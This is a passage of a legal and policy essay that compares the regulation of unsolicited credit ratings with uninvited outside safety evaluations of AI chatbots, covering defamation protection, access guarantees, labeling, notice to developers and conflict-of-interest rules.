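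The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009* (2009) made labeling of unsolicited ratings compulsory. An agency must state prominently whether the issuer participated and whether the agency had access to the issuer's accounts and other relevant internal documents. Readers can then tell a rating based on meetings with the issuer from one based on public filings.

In early 2007 the SEC tried to prevent extortion by proposing to forbid agencies from issuing an unsolicited rating and then asking the issuer to pay for it or for another service. Commenters objected that this would prohibit legitimate business, and the SEC dropped the proposal. The SEC's *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies* (2007) explains that some issuers agree to and help with ratings they never requested. The SEC wanted to learn more about such cases before imposing a ban.

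The SEC instead adopted a rule that forbids agencies from departing from their established rating methods because an issuer did or didn't buy something. The rule's text on FindLaw, current to January 2025, still doesn't ban selling services after an unsolicited rating. The rule clearly forbids what Haas suspected, but a violation would be hard to prove because an agency's methods leave room for judgment, and Moody's could always have cited the recoverables as its reason.

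### Comparing raters with AI evaluators

The comparison in the table is an inference from these judges' and regulators' decisions, none of which was about AI, and a court might not accept it.

| Question | Rating agency without an invitation | AI evaluator without an invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the information come from? | Mostly from accounts that issuers must publish | From answers that the developer's servers produce |
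| Can the company cut off access? | Only to private information | Yes, by closing the account, unless the weights are public |
| Does the law protect the published result? | Yes, strongly, if it is an opinion | Probably, but a failure rate is a factual claim |
| Can the test itself do harm? | No; reading accounts harms nobody | Yes; it can expose personal data or dangerous instructions |
| Who pays? | The agency, which may hope for a fee later | Usually a university, foundation or government |
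| Is there a temptation to extort? | Yes, because agencies sell ratings to issuers | Little for academics; more for firms that sell testing or advice |

The protection for opinions applies less neatly to AI evaluations than to credit ratings. Henry protected Moody's mainly because its words, such as "negative outlook," were too vague to be proven false. A good evaluation makes precise claims, such as that 7 percent of a chatbot's answers contained harmful advice. Anyone with the transcripts can check that, so the evaluator has to rely on the claim being true.

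An evaluator who makes an honest mistake can rely on the actual malice standard. Both sides in the *Compuware* case accepted that a publicly held company was a public figure, and a court would probably treat OpenAI or Anthropic as one too. Batchelder also cited *Bose v. Consumers Union*, a 1984 case in which the Supreme Court sided with the publisher of Consumer Reports over a disputed loudspeaker review. A chatbot evaluation is more like that review than a bond rating.

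In the cases Henry discusses, courts have protected harsh conclusions when the writer disclosed the facts behind them, but one appeals court thought that saying a product "didn't work" could be a factual claim. An evaluator is therefore safer publishing the prompts, grading rules and results than announcing that a chatbot's protections for teenagers don't work.

Evaluators probably don't need to be journalists to get this protection. The law professor Eugene Volokh told the House Financial Services Committee that the First Amendment generally protects speakers equally, so courts don't have to decide who belongs to the media. But he listed conflicting decisions on whether rating agencies can use the journalist's privilege, which lets reporters withhold sources and unpublished material from a court. Moody's and S&P each won that argument in one case, while Fitch lost it in two. An evaluator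 therefore can't safely promise volunteers that their names will stay secret in a lawsuit.

Scheindlin's reasoning suggests that an evaluator who publishes a failure rate has better protection than a consultant who gives it only to paying clients. In Dodd-Frank, Congress increased the rating agencies' liability because investors and the financial system had come to depend on them. If governments start to treat outside evaluations as proof that a model is safe, legislators may eventually want evaluators to face liability as auditors do, especially for findings that were too favorable.

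Credit ratings and AI tests can do harm at different stages. A credit rating does harm when the agency publishes it, sometimes within minutes, and a low one can make default more likely by raising the issuer's interest costs. Publishing a chatbot's failure rate doesn't make the chatbot more dangerous, but testing it can do harm before publication, for instance if the model reveals a stranger's medical history. Developers therefore have a reason to set conditions on testing, whereas issuers never had a similar reason to set conditions on reading their accounts.

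### Publication and access

Moody's needed legal protection only after it published its comment, because the school district could not stop it from forming an opinion. An AI evaluator, by contrast, can lose access to a model before it has anything to publish. The First Amendment limits government action, which includes a court's award of damages but not a company's decision to close an account.

The limits of Batchelder's holding support the same conclusion. A ban on jailbreaks is an express term, and it concerns what the user sends to the model, not what the user publishes. A developer's suit over the prompts would therefore fall outside her holding, although the developer would still have to prove a loss. Breyer made a similar distinction when he refused to let X recover money it had lost because of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's report.

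The rating industry provides the best evidence that freedom to publish isn't enough. Before the financial crisis, banks sold many securities backed by pools of mortgages or other loans. Rating agencies were as free to publish opinions about these securities as about school bonds. But the details of the loans were often private, and the bank arranging the sale gave those details to the agencies it had hired.

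The SEC responded by giving agencies that had not been hired a right of access to information about deals. According to a summary of its proposals on Mondaq (2009), it wanted to make unsolicited ratings easier, to counter the influence banks gained by choosing their own raters. It adopted the plan in *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2009). DFIN (2023), a company that sells compliance services, explains that a hired agency must now list the deals it is rating on a password-protected website and let other registered agencies use the site free of charge. Those agencies can then get the same information about each deal as the hired agency. The European Union (2011) also reasoned that sharing such information could lead to more unsolicited ratings.

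The regulators concluded that the right to publish ratings wasn't enough when the information was private. Their conclusion strongly supports the view that AI evaluators need separate protection for access. It doesn't show that access alone produces many unsolicited ratings, since somebody still has to pay for the work.

If a model's weights are public, however, evaluators can examine them without relying on the developer for access, much as rating agencies can use an issuer's published accounts. Protecting the publication of results then gives evaluators much of the protection they need. Courts may come to protect research methods as well as reports, as the Knight Institute has urged in X's appeal. But a court's refusal to enforce a contract doesn't oblige the company to keep serving the customer.

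### Which conditions could carry over?

Four conditions from the regulation of credit ratings could help make uninvited AI evaluation more trustworthy and easier for developers to accept. Nobody has shown that they would work when extended to AI.

Labeling is the easiest practice to adopt. An evaluator could state at the top of a report whether the developer took part, what access the evaluator had, which model version it tested and when, and who paid. A former rating official told Klein that investors tend to assume an agency has private information and a continuing dialogue with the issuer. Readers of an AI evaluation may similarly assume that the evaluator knows whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. Invited evaluations should carry the same label and also state whether the developer approved the text, because readers need to know about the developer's influence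 as well as any gaps in access.

A rating agency can also give the issuer notice and a chance to reply before publishing. Moody's faxed Compuware its draft report on a Friday and delayed publication until the following Tuesday so that Compuware's chief financial officer could read it. She called the downgrade unjustified but requested only one factual correction, removing a word from IBM's name, and Moody's made it. Batchelder did not treat this review as consent to publication, but she thought it greatly weakened the claim of malice. European rules now require agencies to inform the issuer at least a full working day before publishing, so that it can point out factual errors.

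An AI evaluator could give a developer a few days to check the facts in a draft report, without giving it a veto. This would be separate from the 2024 safe harbor proposal's 90-day delay for fixing flaws. Unlike a rating agency, the evaluator should finish collecting data before giving notice, because a developer that learns of an embarrassing draft could suspend the evaluator's account or change the model while the results are still being checked.

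A ban on selling services to the evaluated company would address extortion. Suppose a firm publishes a table of chatbots' safety scores and then offers the developers at the bottom a $200,000 consulting contract. Even if the scores are honest, the developers will reasonably wonder whether paying would improve them. Under IOSCO's code, rating agencies should separate their ratings from any consulting business, and the SEC has forbidden agencies to advise on the design of securities they rate. A similar rule for AI could bar a firm from selling anything to a developer for a year before and after an uninvited evaluation.

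A ban like this would not affect a university researcher, but it could exclude some of the most skilled testers, since firms that do commissioned work often know the models best. The SEC dropped its own ban for fear of prohibiting too much. A weaker rule, that payment must not affect the score, might be enough for AI even though it is hard to enforce for credit ratings. A score skewed for money is easier to expose than a skewed rating because outsiders can rerun published prompts and regrade the answers, at least while the same version of the model remains available. They can't rerun a ratings committee's private judgment.

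Above all, evaluators need guaranteed access to a minimum of information. For AI, the developer could provide an account for the ordinary version of the model at the ordinary price, allow enough prompts for a serious study, and promise not to change the version until the study ends. The developer would also disclose when a filter had produced a refusal. It could still suspend the account for harm that went beyond the registered test. If each prompt cost the developer two cents to answer, the 2,000 prompts in the self-harm study would cost it $40 before subtracting what the researcher paid, so computing costs are a weak objection to studies of this size. Checking registrations would probably cost more.

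The SEC's rule is only a partial model for this. It gives other agencies the same information that the hired agency gets, which is safe because the information describes loan pools. A developer has good reason not to give every applicant the version with fewer safeguards that invited testers get, since that version could help someone build a weapon. The guarantee would therefore have to be limited to what ordinary customers can use.

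The SEC also restricts access to the information to registered agencies that certify every year that they will respect limits on how they use it. If an agency looks at the files for ten or more securities in a year, it must rate at least a tenth of them, which discourages agencies from seeking access only to collect data. An AI rule could similarly require people who accept guaranteed access to publish their results. But the United States has only about ten registered rating agencies, and a registration system on that scale would exclude the graduate students, journalists and artists who do much of the uninvited testing.
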